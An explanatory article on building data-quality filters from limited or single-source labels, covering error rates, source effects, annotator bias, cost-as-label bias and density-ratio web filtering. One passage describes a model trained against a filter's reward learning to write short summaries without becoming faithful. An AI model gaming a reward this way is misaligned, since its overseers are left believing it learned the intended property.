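# Training quality filters from scarce, noisy or single-source labels

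## What a quality filter does, and what it means to track a target

A quality filter consists of a learned model that scores every item in a large collection and a threshold for deciding which items to keep. The filter keeps items that score above the threshold and discards the rest. The items may be web pages, answers to questions, or summaries of documents. People build filters when they want items to have some property, such as a summary making only claims that its source document supports, but have too many items to check by hand. Instead, a few people or one large, expensive model judges a sample. A smaller model learns to imitate those judgements and then scores the whole collection.

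Each item is an *output*, whoever or whatever wrote it. The *target* is the property the filter is meant to detect. A *label* is a recorded judgement about one output, and the model learns from labels. The *score* is the number the model gives an output, and the *threshold* is the cutoff that turns the score into a decision. A label can be wrong about the target, for example because an annotator misread the source document or followed a rule that differed slightly from faithfulness, and the model still learns from it.

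### Four jobs for a filter

Filters handle the most material when they select training text for language models. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, a classifier learns from those numbers to distinguish a small collection of good documents from ordinary web text, and the top-scoring fraction of the web text becomes the training set. GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM all used some version of this. Nait Saada and colleagues doubt that the score should be called quality, since strictly it measures how likely a document is to have come from the good collection.

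FineWeb-Edu, a public set of educational web text, started from grades instead. Its makers had the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 web pages for educational quality on a scale from 0 to 5 (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). They trained a small model on those grades, ran it over 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) of web text with a threshold of 3, and kept 1.3 trillion. Grading every page with a large model would have been very expensive. *LittleLearner* (2026), which filters FineWeb-Edu further to primary-school material, estimates that labeling all of FineWeb-Edu with a commercial language model would cost about $46 million.

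A filter can also screen a model's output before readers see it. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built one for a story generator in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). Contractors read three sentences of a story plus one that the generator had added, and marked whether a character was injured in the new sentence. A classifier trained on these labels scored new continuations for injury, and the filter rejected any that scored above roughly 0.2%. Contractors could also answer "Unsure", so even with careful readers, the team had to decide how to turn a judgement into a label. It counted those answers as injuries because it wanted a cautious classifier.

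A third use of a quality filter is to choose among candidate answers. A model attempts the same problem many times, the filter discards the attempts it scores as wrong, and the user gets one of those left. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 attempts per problem and filtered them with ordinary language models prompted to answer "correct" or "incorrect". On a set of fairly easy maths problems, filtering shrank the gap between a small model and a larger one of the same family from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

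Finally, the verdict can serve as a reward. A model in training produces answers, a checker accepts or rejects them, and the training makes the accepted kind more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the errors such checkers make. Many of the checkers are matching rules or software tests rather than learned models, but the arithmetic of their errors is the same as for learned filters. Unlike a filter's other uses, this one changes the outputs being judged, so the kinds of answers the filter wrongly accepts also become more common.

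### Few labels, noisy labels, labels from one source

A model might learn to grade school essays from teachers' marks. If the only available teacher has had time to mark just forty essays, the labels are scarce. If a dozen tired teachers split a large pile and get some of the marks wrong, the labels are noisy. If one teacher who favours neat handwriting marks the whole pile, the labels come from a single source, and that preference affects every one of them. This is called a *source effect*, and it matters a great deal when choosing who or what supplies the labels.

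Real filters run into all of these problems. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes a Romanian version of the educational filter that started from 100 graded texts: 50 annotated by hand, and 50 translated from FineWeb-Edu that kept the old classifier's scores. These were too few to train much, so they were used to choose the best language model for labelling, and that model graded a larger set. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives a typical figure for label noise. Annotators decided whether answers had support, and where three of them voted independently, their agreement was 0.46 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The answers were hard cases by design, but those are the cases people want a filter for.

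FineWeb-Edu is a clear example of single-source labeling, since the same Llama model produced all 460,000 of its grades. Such labels can be very consistent, which makes them look better than they are, because a grader can be consistently biased, like the teacher swayed by handwriting. A shortage of labels can also lead to reliance on a single source, as when the Romanian team made up for scarce labels by using those from one model.

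### A worked example

Suppose a filter is meant to remove unfaithful summaries, those that state something the source document does not support. It receives 10,000 summaries, of which 7,000 are faithful. It keeps 90% of the faithful ones and 20% of the unfaithful ones.

| | Kept | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 6,300 | 700 | 7,000 |
| Unfaithful | 600 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| All | 6,900 | 3,100 | 10,000 |

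By the usual standard, this filter does well. It raised the share of faithful summaries from 70% to 91.3% (6,300 of the 6,900 it kept). But 700 of the 3,100 summaries it discarded, more than one in five, were also faithful, and in ordinary use nobody reads the discards.

Discarding an output that has the target property is a *wrong rejection*. Here the rate is 700 out of 7,000, or 10%. Keeping an output that lacks the property is a *wrong acceptance*, and the rate is 600 out of 3,000, or 20%. A single index, which statisticians call Youden's J, combines the two:

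J = 1 − (wrong-rejection rate) − (wrong-acceptance rate) = 1 − 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.70

A perfect filter has a J of 1. A filter that decides by coin toss has a J of 0, and so does one that keeps everything, because it accepts every bad output as well as every good one. If J is below 0, reversing every verdict would improve the filter.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues for J over the more familiar measures because J does not depend on the share of outputs that were good to begin with. If the filter in the example is given 10,000 summaries of which only 3,000 are faithful, it keeps 2,700 faithful ones and 1,400 unfaithful ones. The faithful share of what it keeps drops from 91.3% to 65.9%, although the filter has not changed and J is still 0.70.

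J also has a concrete meaning when the filter's verdicts serve to compare two systems. Say one summariser is faithful 70% of the time and another 60%. The filter keeps 69% of the first system's summaries and 62% of the second's. A true difference of 10 points has come out as 7, which is 10 multiplied by J. (*Balanced accuracy*, the average of the two rates of correct decisions, carries the same information on another scale: it is 0.85 here, and J is twice that minus 1.)

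J weights the two errors equally, but one usually matters more than the other. On two sets of graded reading texts, the filtering in *LittleLearner* let almost no advanced material through but kept only 35–42% of the primary-school texts it was meant to keep, which gives a J of around 0.4. The filter's builders chose this trade-off because they wanted a sharp boundary and could accept the losses.

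Most papers call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives", and the terms swap meaning depending on which class the paper calls positive, though J is the same either way. Gupta and Joshi treat "good" as positive, so their false positive is a wrong acceptance and their false negative a wrong rejection. Ziegler and colleagues treat "injurious" as positive, so their false positive rate of about 25% is the share of harmless continuations the filter rejected, and their false negatives, 2 out of 2,447, are injurious continuations it accepted.

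### Three senses of tracking

People say that a filter "tracks" its target and can mean any of three things by it.

*Label agreement* is the easiest to measure. The builder sets aside some labelled outputs before training, then compares the trained filter's decisions with those labels. FineWeb-Edu's filter reached an F1 of 82% on a held-out set. F1 combines the share of kept pages that deserved keeping with the share of deserving pages that the filter kept. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports this score "treating Llama 3 annotations as ground-truth", so it measures how well a small model imitates a large one.

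*Agreement in use* is how well the filter keeps outputs that have the target property and discards those that don't, measured on the outputs it will actually process. This is what the person running the filter cares about. The 90% and 20% in the worked example are figures of this kind. Calculating them requires knowing which summaries are truly faithful, and in practice that knowledge has to come from an audit, a careful check of a small sample.

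The most demanding sense of tracking a target is *response to the property*. If the target is faithfulness, changing one date in a faithful summary so that it contradicts the source should lower the score, but rewriting the original summary in shorter sentences with the same facts should not change it.

Good label agreement guarantees neither of the others, partly because the labels may record something other than the target. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected 900 answers to general-knowledge questions and had a person mark each for factual correctness; 499 were correct. They then labelled the same answers automatically, using several methods that compare an answer with a short reference answer. Such comparisons easily go wrong when an answer contains more information than the reference. If the reference is "Paris"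 and the answer is "Paris, on the Seine", the added detail is true but the reference does not support it. One method, a model that tests whether the reference entails the answer, marked 468 of the 499 correct answers as hallucinated. A filter that reproduced those labels exactly would have perfect label agreement but would discard 94% of the correct answers.

Even a strong model, GPT-5.4, rejected 381 of the 499 correct answers when the prompt asked whether the reference supported them. When the prompt asked about factual correctness instead, it rejected 76, but the number of bad answers it accepted rose from 4 to 47. Support from the source is often the right target for summaries, as Valjakka and colleagues point out, so labels that are useless for judging correctness can still be right for filtering summaries.

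FineWeb-Edu has a milder version of this gap. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had people grade 100 web pages by the criteria FineWeb-Edu's makers gave to Llama. The human grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a closely related Llama model. The study used pages whose scores were easy to shift by rewording, so the gap across the whole web may well be smaller.

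Even a filter trained on perfect labels can become less accurate when the outputs it judges change. Zhou and colleagues tested one verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, on wrong maths answers from different models. It rejected 68% of those written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, and 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, whereas a strong model's wrong answer is usually consistent. In the worked example, replacing the summariser with a better one could raise the 20% wrong-acceptance rate even if the filter stayed the same, and testing on the old held-out set would not reveal the increase.

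Held-out labels barely test whether a filter responds to the target property. Suppose every unfaithful summary in the training data came from an old system that wrote at length. A filter that measured only length would score perfectly on the held-out labels, because they come from the same data. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in five public label sets used to validate language-model judges. Given pairs of outputs, predictors that read only surface form reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, compared with roughly 50% for random guessing. The difference is modest, but it means that a filter can earn part of any agreement score on those sets without assessing quality.

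FineWeb-Edu's filter responds to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information unchanged. The mean score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Some of that rise may be justified, since a better organised page probably teaches a little better. Still, the rise appeared in all 26 subject areas they examined.

A filter must also change its score when the quality it targets changes, which is harder than keeping the score steady when only the style changes. A filter that gives every output the same score is perfectly stable, but it doesn't track the target. Chen and colleagues tested seven language-model judges on both requirements, using the question of whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct answer. The judges kept their verdict 94.5%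 of the time when an edit should have made no difference, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when it should have changed. For edits that deleted a hedge, such as turning "may improve" into "improves", the figure was 21%. People usually test for stability, and by that test these judges looked reliable even though they missed most of the changes that mattered. The study is a preprint about one rather subtle property, and a looser stability requirement would have raised the 31.9%.

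Whether a filter needs to pass this last test depends on how it is used. A filter that scores summaries by length can agree with the target as long as length and faithfulness are correlated, and that may be enough for cleaning a fixed set of summaries. It isn't enough when the filter is used as a reward, because the model being trained can then learn to write short summaries without learning to write faithful ones.

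## Choosing the reference that supplies the labels

A *reference source* is whatever supplies a filter's labels, such as a panel of experts, a crowd of online workers, a language model, an answer key or a set of software tests. Each source influences the labels in its own way, and the filter can learn this source effect along with the target. Collecting more labels from the same source doesn't reveal the effect.

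### Three parts of a label

Suppose someone grades summaries for faithfulness on a continuous scale. Each grade is a sum:

label = target + source effect + random error

Here the target is the summary's faithfulness, and the source effect might be a few extra marks for short sentences. Random error is the part of a grade that would change if the same source graded the same summary again. Suppose the three parts are unrelated and the grades are scaled so that their variance, a measure of how much they differ between summaries, is 1. Suppose also that the target contributes 0.5 of that variance, the source effect 0.3 and random error 0.2.

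Nothing in a summary predicts the random error, so a filter with plenty of training labels learns the other two parts. We can compare this imitating filter with an ideal one that scores only the target. The correlation between two quantities is their covariance (the variance they share) divided by the product of their standard deviations.

| Correlation with | Imitating filter (target + source effect) | Ideal filter (target only) |
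|---|---|---|
| New labels from the same source | 0.8 / √0.8 = 0.89 | 0.5 / √0.5 = 0.71 |
| The target | 0.5 / √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.79 | 1 |
| Labels from an independent second source of the same make-up | 0.5 / √0.8 = 0.56 | 0.5 / √0.5 = 0.71 |

The usual held-out test measures the first row, and it ranks the worse filter higher. Labels from the second source rank the two filters correctly.

A builder with one source can have it grade everything twice. The two sets of grades correlate at 0.8, so random error makes up 0.2 of the variance, but the builder can't tell how much of the remaining 0.8 comes from the target and how much from the source effect. Averaging many grades from one source cancels the random error but not the source effect, so the correlation with the target never rises above 0.79. Averaging one grade from each of two independent sources gives 0.82.

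*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses terms from educational testing to describe these problems in the scoring of generated text. Random error reduces a measure's *reliability*, and systematic error reduces its *validity*. The source effect is systematic, so high reliability is no evidence that it is small.

With yes-or-no labels, the source effect multiplies the true probability instead of adding to it. Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process*, consider annotators who mark the fake reviews they find and leave everything else unmarked. The chance that a review gets marked is the chance that it is fake, multiplied by the chance that an annotator picks out a fake of that kind. If annotators mark 30% of some kind of review, all of them could be fake and the annotators catch 30%,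 or 30% could be fake and the annotators catch every one. Shajarisales and colleagues separate the two chances by assuming that an annotator's chance of picking out a fake changes more smoothly with a review's features than the chance of its being fake. This assumption about the source may be reasonable, but the labels alone can't confirm it.

### Measuring by more than one method

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with personality tests. A questionnaire score for honesty reflects both a person's honesty and how they answer questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that with a single method "one has no way of distinguishing trait variance from unwanted method variance". They asked researchers to measure several traits, each by several methods, and to tabulate all the correlations. Measures of the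 same trait by different methods should agree, and should agree better than measures of different traits that share a method.

Few studies passed. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates seem to have rated how much they approved of each child. The word-association test was very noisy, which lowers any correlation with it, but by the usual formula, the noise in the two measures would still have allowed a correlation of up to 0.48.

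Measuring a second trait matters because two methods can share a bias. Experts and a language model may agree closely on which summaries are faithful only because both give high marks to fluent prose. If the experts' faithfulness grades correlate as well with the model's *fluency* grades as with its faithfulness grades, the agreement is not evidence about faithfulness in particular. Xiao and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to human ratings of summaries and reported a "conflated validity structure", meaning that the ratings did not cleanly separate the qualities they were supposed to measure.

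### Learning the annotator

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested directly whether models learn source effects. They used three datasets written by crowd workers: OpenBookQA (5,457 science questions by 84 people), CommonsenseQA (11,096 questions by 132 people) and MNLI (402,517 sentence pairs by 380 people, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other). A few writers produced most of each dataset. The team trained BERT, a small language model, on each one.

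Telling the model who had written each example raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The gain on CommonsenseQA was 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. When given only the text, the model identified the five most prolific CommonsenseQA writers with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, but its F1 scores on MNLI stayed below 0.5.

The third experiment held out every question by certain writers and trained on the rest. On OpenBookQA, holding out each of five groups of minor writers lowered accuracy by 12 to 23 points compared with a random held-out set of the same size. These test sets had only between 45 and 130 questions, and results varied a lot between runs, but all five groups showed a large drop. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell in roughly half the cases.

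Geva and colleagues tested whether the held-out writers had just written harder questions. They took each of the five most prolific writers in turn and moved 10% to 30% of the writer's held-out examples into the training set, removing other training examples to keep its size constant. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points. Inherently hard questions wouldn't become easy that way, so familiarity with the writer must have helped. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed, possibly because the dataset has far more examples and spreads them more evenly over its writers.

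These annotators wrote the text as well as the answers, which gave the model more to recognise than people who only grade summaries would. The recommendation to have different people supply the training and test labels still applies. In the worked example, following it moves the test from the first row of the table towards the third, but probably not all the way, because new annotators working from the same instructions share whatever bias the instructions contain.

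### Cost in place of need

Some labels come from records created for other purposes. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for an extra-care programme. The score was meant to reflect need for care, but the label was the patient's cost in the following year. At the hospital they examined, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for enrolment, so the score worked as a filter.

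The score predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. Among patients at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. This gap arose because cost depends on how much care people receive for a given level of illness. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. The model was not given patients' race, but its accurate cost predictions reproduced this difference. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a score without the gap in health by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold for automatic identification with sicker Black patients below it. The Black share of those identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

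A count of diagnoses has a source effect too, because people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. However, blood pressure and blood sugar readings supported the same conclusion as the diagnoses, which is the kind of agreement between methods that Campbell and Fiske wanted.

The team then trained three new models that differed only in the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. The figure was 21.0% with avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% with active chronic conditions. Ordinary performance measures barely reflected this difference. The total-cost model's highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs and 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, while the chronic-conditions model's group accounted for 12.1% and 14.8%.

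The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Changing the label to a mixture of health and cost, with the same inputs and training process, reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Cost had seemed a sensible label, and much of the industry used it. Other convenient by-products carry similar risks when used as labels, such as the amount of editing a translator does as a label for translation quality.

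### What each source tends to add

Experts usually make fewer random errors. In the qualification task for *LongEval* (2023), annotators looked for errors planted in summaries, so the right answers were known. Crowd workers got 62% right, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience got 90% right, with a kappa of 0.71. But experts also tend to share an interpretation of the instructions. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), three master's students rated summaries of product reviews, then discussed their differences until no two ratings were more than a point apart. Discussion catches oversights, but it can also spread one person's reading of the rules to the others, and the resulting agreement isn't evidence from three separate judgements.

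Crowd workers are fast. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) mentions a project that collected 7,000 annotations in a day. But besides making random errors, crowd workers may let their general impression of a text affect every grade they give it. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, had both experts and crowd workers rate summaries from 16 models on 100 news articles. One summary matched its article but awkwardly repeated the word "camera" three times. On a five-point scale, experts gave it 5.0 for consistency with the article and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd gave it 3.2 and 2.8. That is only one summary, but *HaRiM+* (2022) plotted the two groups' average ratings for the whole dataset and found no apparent relation between them.

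Labels from a single language model are consistent but tend to favor certain styles. Switching to another model may not help much. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewriting text in the style of Wikipedia raised its scores from the FineWeb-Edu filter and from two filters trained on other language models' labels. All three filters shared an embedding model, which may partly explain the result.

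Scoring against an answer key tends to penalise correct answers that include more than the key, like "Paris, on the Seine" in the previous section. Keys can also be wrong. Some of the human-written reference summaries in *SummEval* contain click-bait, and experts gave one of these 2.0 for consistency, lower than many machine-written summaries would get.

A test suite checks a program only on the inputs its author thought of. It accepts a program that fails only on other inputs, and it may reject a correct program for returning results in a different order when the task didn't specify one. Deterministic tests give the same verdict every time, so their reliability is perfect even when the source effect is large.

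### What "independent" has to mean

A reference source should be independent of the system whose outputs the filter judges. Suppose a language model labels its own summaries. If it misreads a date in the source document when writing a summary, it may well misread the date again when checking the summary, and label the error faithful. The labels are then least reliable on the mistakes that this model makes. Tests written by the model whose code they check have the same weakness. With human graders, the usual risk is that a model's reputation influences their ratings, so *One Prompt To Rule Them All* did not tell raters which model had produced which summary.

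The sources also have to be independent of each other. Campbell and Fiske give an example from an assessment of clinical psychologists. Staff and teammates agreed at 0.71 on how assertive each person was, while teammates' ratings and self-ratings agreed at only 0.46. But the staff could see the teammates' ratings when they made their own. Agreement could also have been raised because both groups were outside observers and each group's ratings were averaged over three judges, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.71 came from copying.

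A second source can favor the wrong filter even if it shares less than half of its source effect with the first. In the worked example, if the two sources share 0.2 of their 0.3 source effects, the imitating filter's correlation with the second source rises from 0.56 to 0.78. The ideal filter's stays at 0.71, so the wrong filter again scores higher. This happens whenever the shared part exceeds about 0.13. A second language model, or a second group of annotators with the same instructions, could easily share that much.

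### Paying for a second source

Most projects can't afford to label everything twice, but a second source can label a random subset of the outputs the first has labelled. If the first source also relabels part of that subset, the builder can estimate all three terms. In the worked example, the first source agrees with itself at 0.8 and with the second source at 0.5, so the source effect is 0.3. This estimate assumes that the sources are independent and have a similar make-up. The requirements are looser for choosing between filters. A noisy but independent second source still ranks filters correctly if it supplies enough labels, because its extra random error lowers every filter's correlation by the same proportion.

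A correlation of 0.5 has a margin of error of about ±0.15 with 100 doubly labelled summaries and about ±0.07 with 400. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* had three raters grade 416 summaries for seven qualities, which took 8,736 ratings. Grading the same summaries only for faithfulness and fluency would take 2,496. Double labelling also reduces coverage. If experts can supply 1,000 labels and 400 go to summaries already labelled, 600 are left for new ones.

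The two sources may disagree badly. Campbell and Fiske list the possible reasons: neither source measures the target, only one does, or the target isn't a single property. The last is quite plausible for summaries. One source may accept a true statement that isn't in the document, while the other labels it unfaithful. Reading a few dozen of the disputed summaries should show whether this is happening. If it is, the builder has to decide which property the filter should measure before buying more labels.

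## Training on one collection of good texts or one annotator model

Many builders of web-text filters use only one reference source. Some train a classifier to tell a trusted collection of texts, such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages. Others have one language model grade a sample of pages and train a smaller model to copy the grades. In both cases, the filter learns the peculiarities of its source along with the quality it is meant to measure. With a trusted collection, builders can even work out in advance which texts the filter will score too high or too low.

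### From GPT-3's filter to DCLM

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI used a trusted collection to filter the web text for its language model GPT-3. The good examples came from WebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted), Wikipedia and a set of books. The other examples were raw pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. OpenAI turned each document into a list of numbers recording the words it contained, then trained a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. This simple model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

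GPT-3's filter selected documents partly at random, favoring those with high scores, instead of using a fixed threshold. For each document, the team drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the document if the number was greater than 1 − score. At the setting they chose, the chance of keeping a document was 1 / (2 − score)⁹. A document with a score of 1 was always kept, one with 0.9 was kept 42% of the time, and one with 0.5 was kept 2.6% of the time. Even a document with a score of 0 had a 1 in 512 chance, because the team wanted to include some documents that didn't resemble the trusted collection. *The Pile* (2021), which describes a public training set, reports that a rebuilt version of this filter kept about 6% of the crawl at the same setting.

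In the later project DataComp for Language Models (DCLM), Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared filters by training models on differently filtered text, keeping the rest of the training recipe fixed, and testing the models on up to 53 tasks. Their best filter used fastText, a very fast classifier based on words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half from a trusted collection and half from the crawl, and kept the top-scoring 10% of pages. The trusted collection was an unusual mix of OpenHermes 2.5, a set of synthetic instructions with answers, and popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

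Li and colleagues also tried more conventional collections with the same classifier and 10% threshold. The scores below are for models with 7 billion parameters on CORE, a set of 22 tasks where 0 means random guessing and 100 means every answer is right.

| Trusted collection | CORE score |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and Explain Like I'm Five | 41.0 |
| A mixture like GPT-3's | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
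| OpenWebText2 (a public imitation of WebText) | 34.7 |

Changing only the trusted collection moved the score by 6 points. Some of that difference may be due to chance, since the team lacked the resources to repeat runs often enough to measure the variation between them.

### What the score ranks

Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of reference texts and crawl pages. Write p_reference(x) for the probability of drawing a text like x from the trusted collection, and p_crawl(x) for the probability of drawing one from the crawl. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x came from the trusted collection is

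score(x) = p_reference(x) / (p_reference(x) + p_crawl(x)) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1), where r(x) = p_reference(x) / p_crawl(x)

An ideal classifier outputs this probability. Since r / (r + 1) increases with r, the filter ranks pages by r, the *density ratio*. If the training set has more crawl pages than reference texts, the 1 in the formula becomes a larger number, which lowers every page's score but doesn't change their order. The lower scores affect a rule like GPT-3's, which uses the score itself, but not a filter that keeps the top 10%.

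So a page ranks high if it is common in the trusted collection and rare in the crawl, and nothing in the formula refers to quality. Suppose texts have just two features. Informative texts make up 90% of the reference and 30% of the crawl. Texts in an encyclopaedic style make up 90% of the reference and 5% of the crawl. If the two features are independent within each collection, the shares multiply:

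| Kind of text | Share of reference | Share of crawl | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative, encyclopaedic | 81% | 1.5% | 54 |
| Uninformative, encyclopaedic | 9% | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| Informative, plain | 9% | 28.5% | 0.32 |
| Uninformative, plain | 1% | 66.5% | 0.015 |

Uninformative text in an encyclopaedic style ranks above informative text in a plain style, with eight times the odds of coming from the reference collection. Being informative multiplies a text's odds by 3, while the encyclopaedic style multiplies them by 18 because so few crawl pages are written that way.

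A filter that keeps the top 10% of pages includes all the encyclopaedic ones, which make up 5% of the crawl, and fills the other half with informative plain pages. This raises the informative share from 30% to 65%. The filter also discards 78% of the informative pages. Most of these had to go at that threshold, but the rest were displaced by uninformative encyclopaedic pages. A stricter filter that keeps the top 5% includes only the encyclopaedic pages, of which 30% are informative, the same share as in the unfiltered crawl. Real pages have far more than two features and their scores vary smoothly, so the effect will be less clear-cut, but a stricter threshold can still lower quality in the same way.

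*CCNet* (2019) scores a page by how well a language model trained on Wikipedia predicts its text. Unlike the ratio, this measures only resemblance to Wikipedia and ignores how common such pages are in the crawl. Scored by p_reference(x) alone, the two middle rows of the table would tie at 9%. The ratio ranks the uninformative text higher because the crawl contains little encyclopaedic writing.

A builder can neutralise a feature like style by making it equally common on both sides of the training set. If 90% of the crawl examples were encyclopaedic too, the classifier couldn't use style to tell the two sides apart. Nait Saada and colleagues did this for length. One of their trusted collections was OpenOrca, a large set of questions with machine-written answers. Its texts are shorter than typical web pages, so the classifier gave higher scores to short pages. Changing which lengths of OpenOrca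 text they trained on didn't remove the effect, but choosing crawl examples of similar length did. Matching works only for features the builder has thought of and can measure.

### Learning from good examples and unlabelled ones

The crawl contains good pages as well as bad ones, so the classifier learns from some examples labelled good and others with no label. Statisticians call this *positive-unlabelled learning*. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto worked out in 2008 when the missing labels do no harm.

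Take the 10,000 summaries from the first section, of which 7,000 are faithful. Suppose a checker marks 1,400 of the faithful ones, chosen at random, and leaves everything else unmarked. Every faithful summary then has the same chance of a mark, c = 1,400 / 7,000 = 0.2, and for any kind of summary x,

P(marked | x) = c × P(faithful | x)

A classifier trained to tell marked summaries from unmarked ones estimates the probability that a summary is marked. Suppose a random 20% of faithful summaries are marked, and no unfaithful ones are. A kind of summary that is faithful 90% of the time then scores 0.18, and one that is faithful half the time scores 0.10. These scores are too low to be probabilities of faithfulness, but they rank summaries correctly, so a filter that keeps a fixed top fraction can use them as they are. Dividing them by c, the fraction of faithful summaries that are marked, gives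 the probabilities. Elkan and Noto estimated c by averaging the classifier's scores over marked examples held out of its training. That estimate is right if faithful and unfaithful examples never look alike.

Suppose short summaries are easier for the checker to verify, so it marks 35% of the short faithful ones but only 5% of the long faithful ones. If half of the faithful summaries are short, the total is still 1,400. A kind of short summary that is faithful half the time now scores 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175, while a kind of long summary that is faithful 90% of the time scores 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The less faithful kind now scores higher, and no single constant can correct this because c depends on length. Shajarisales and colleagues faced the same product of two probabilities with fake reviews.

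Trusted web collections such as Wikipedia or a set of popular Reddit links are not random samples of the web's good pages, so they have the same problem as the checker who marks mostly short summaries. In the two-feature example, a reference drawn at random from the crawl's informative pages would have given every informative page a ratio of 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, whatever its style. Informative encyclopaedic pages had a ratio of 54 only because the reference was so unusual in style. This suggests a rough check for builders. If they think a tenth of the crawl is good and the classifier's scores imply ratios well above 10, the trusted collection differs from the good part of the crawl in something besides quality.

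### Better benchmark scores, worse predictions of the reference

People often justify using a trusted collection by saying that they would train on it directly if it were large enough, and that filtering finds more text like it. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this idea by training models with 350 million parameters on the top-scoring fraction of a large crawl, varying the fraction and using five different trusted collections. They measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and how well it predicted the text of the trusted collection.

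Accuracy generally rose as the filter got stricter. The main exception was a collection of mathematical web pages, where very strict filtering lowered accuracy, probably because the selected text was too specialised. For every collection except ARC-Easy, the error in predicting the trusted texts (the *loss*) fell at first as the filter got stricter, then rose. With two of the collections, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted texts worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. If filtering simply found more text like the trusted texts, the loss should have kept falling.

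To find out why, the team scored the texts of one trusted collection with its own filter and divided them into ten groups. As the filter got stricter, models steadily improved on the highest-scoring group, whose texts were least like the crawl, but their loss rose sharply on the lowest-scoring group. The density ratio explains this, because a strict filter favors the part of the trusted collection that looks least like the web and leaves out the rest. It therefore filters the trusted collection as well as the crawl. Since much of the crawl is junk, the part left out may well be the worse part of the collection. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the filter works more by removing bad text than by finding text like the trusted collection.

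They supported this with a second experiment, in which filtering with a new trusted collection beat training on it, even though it was large enough to train on directly. The collection was the top 20% of the crawl as scored with OpenOrca. A model trained on it reached an accuracy of 50.1%. When they used it as the reference for another round of filtering, a model trained on the top 1% reached 53.8%.

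Removing bad text probably explains only part of the improvement. If it explained all of it, accuracy should have levelled off once the worst pages were gone, but it mostly kept rising as the fraction of pages kept shrank. The team also found that the selected pages became more similar to the benchmark questions in subject and style, which would raise benchmark scores by itself. These results all come from very small models, and larger ones might respond differently to a narrow range of text.

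The team also tested whether the filter's scores order text by quality in a way that doesn't depend on benchmarks. If one set of texts is cleaner than another, it should be easier to learn from, so a model trained on the clean set might predict even the dirty set better than a model trained on the dirty set does. This mostly held when the team made text dirty on purpose by shuffling the words in some documents, but it didn't hold for pages grouped by filter score. By this measure, pages with middling scores made better training text than either the bottom 30% or the top 5%.

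### Whose writing gets a high score

The density ratio also affects the people who write web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high school newspapers. They matched the schools to census and education records and compared average scores for 968 schools.

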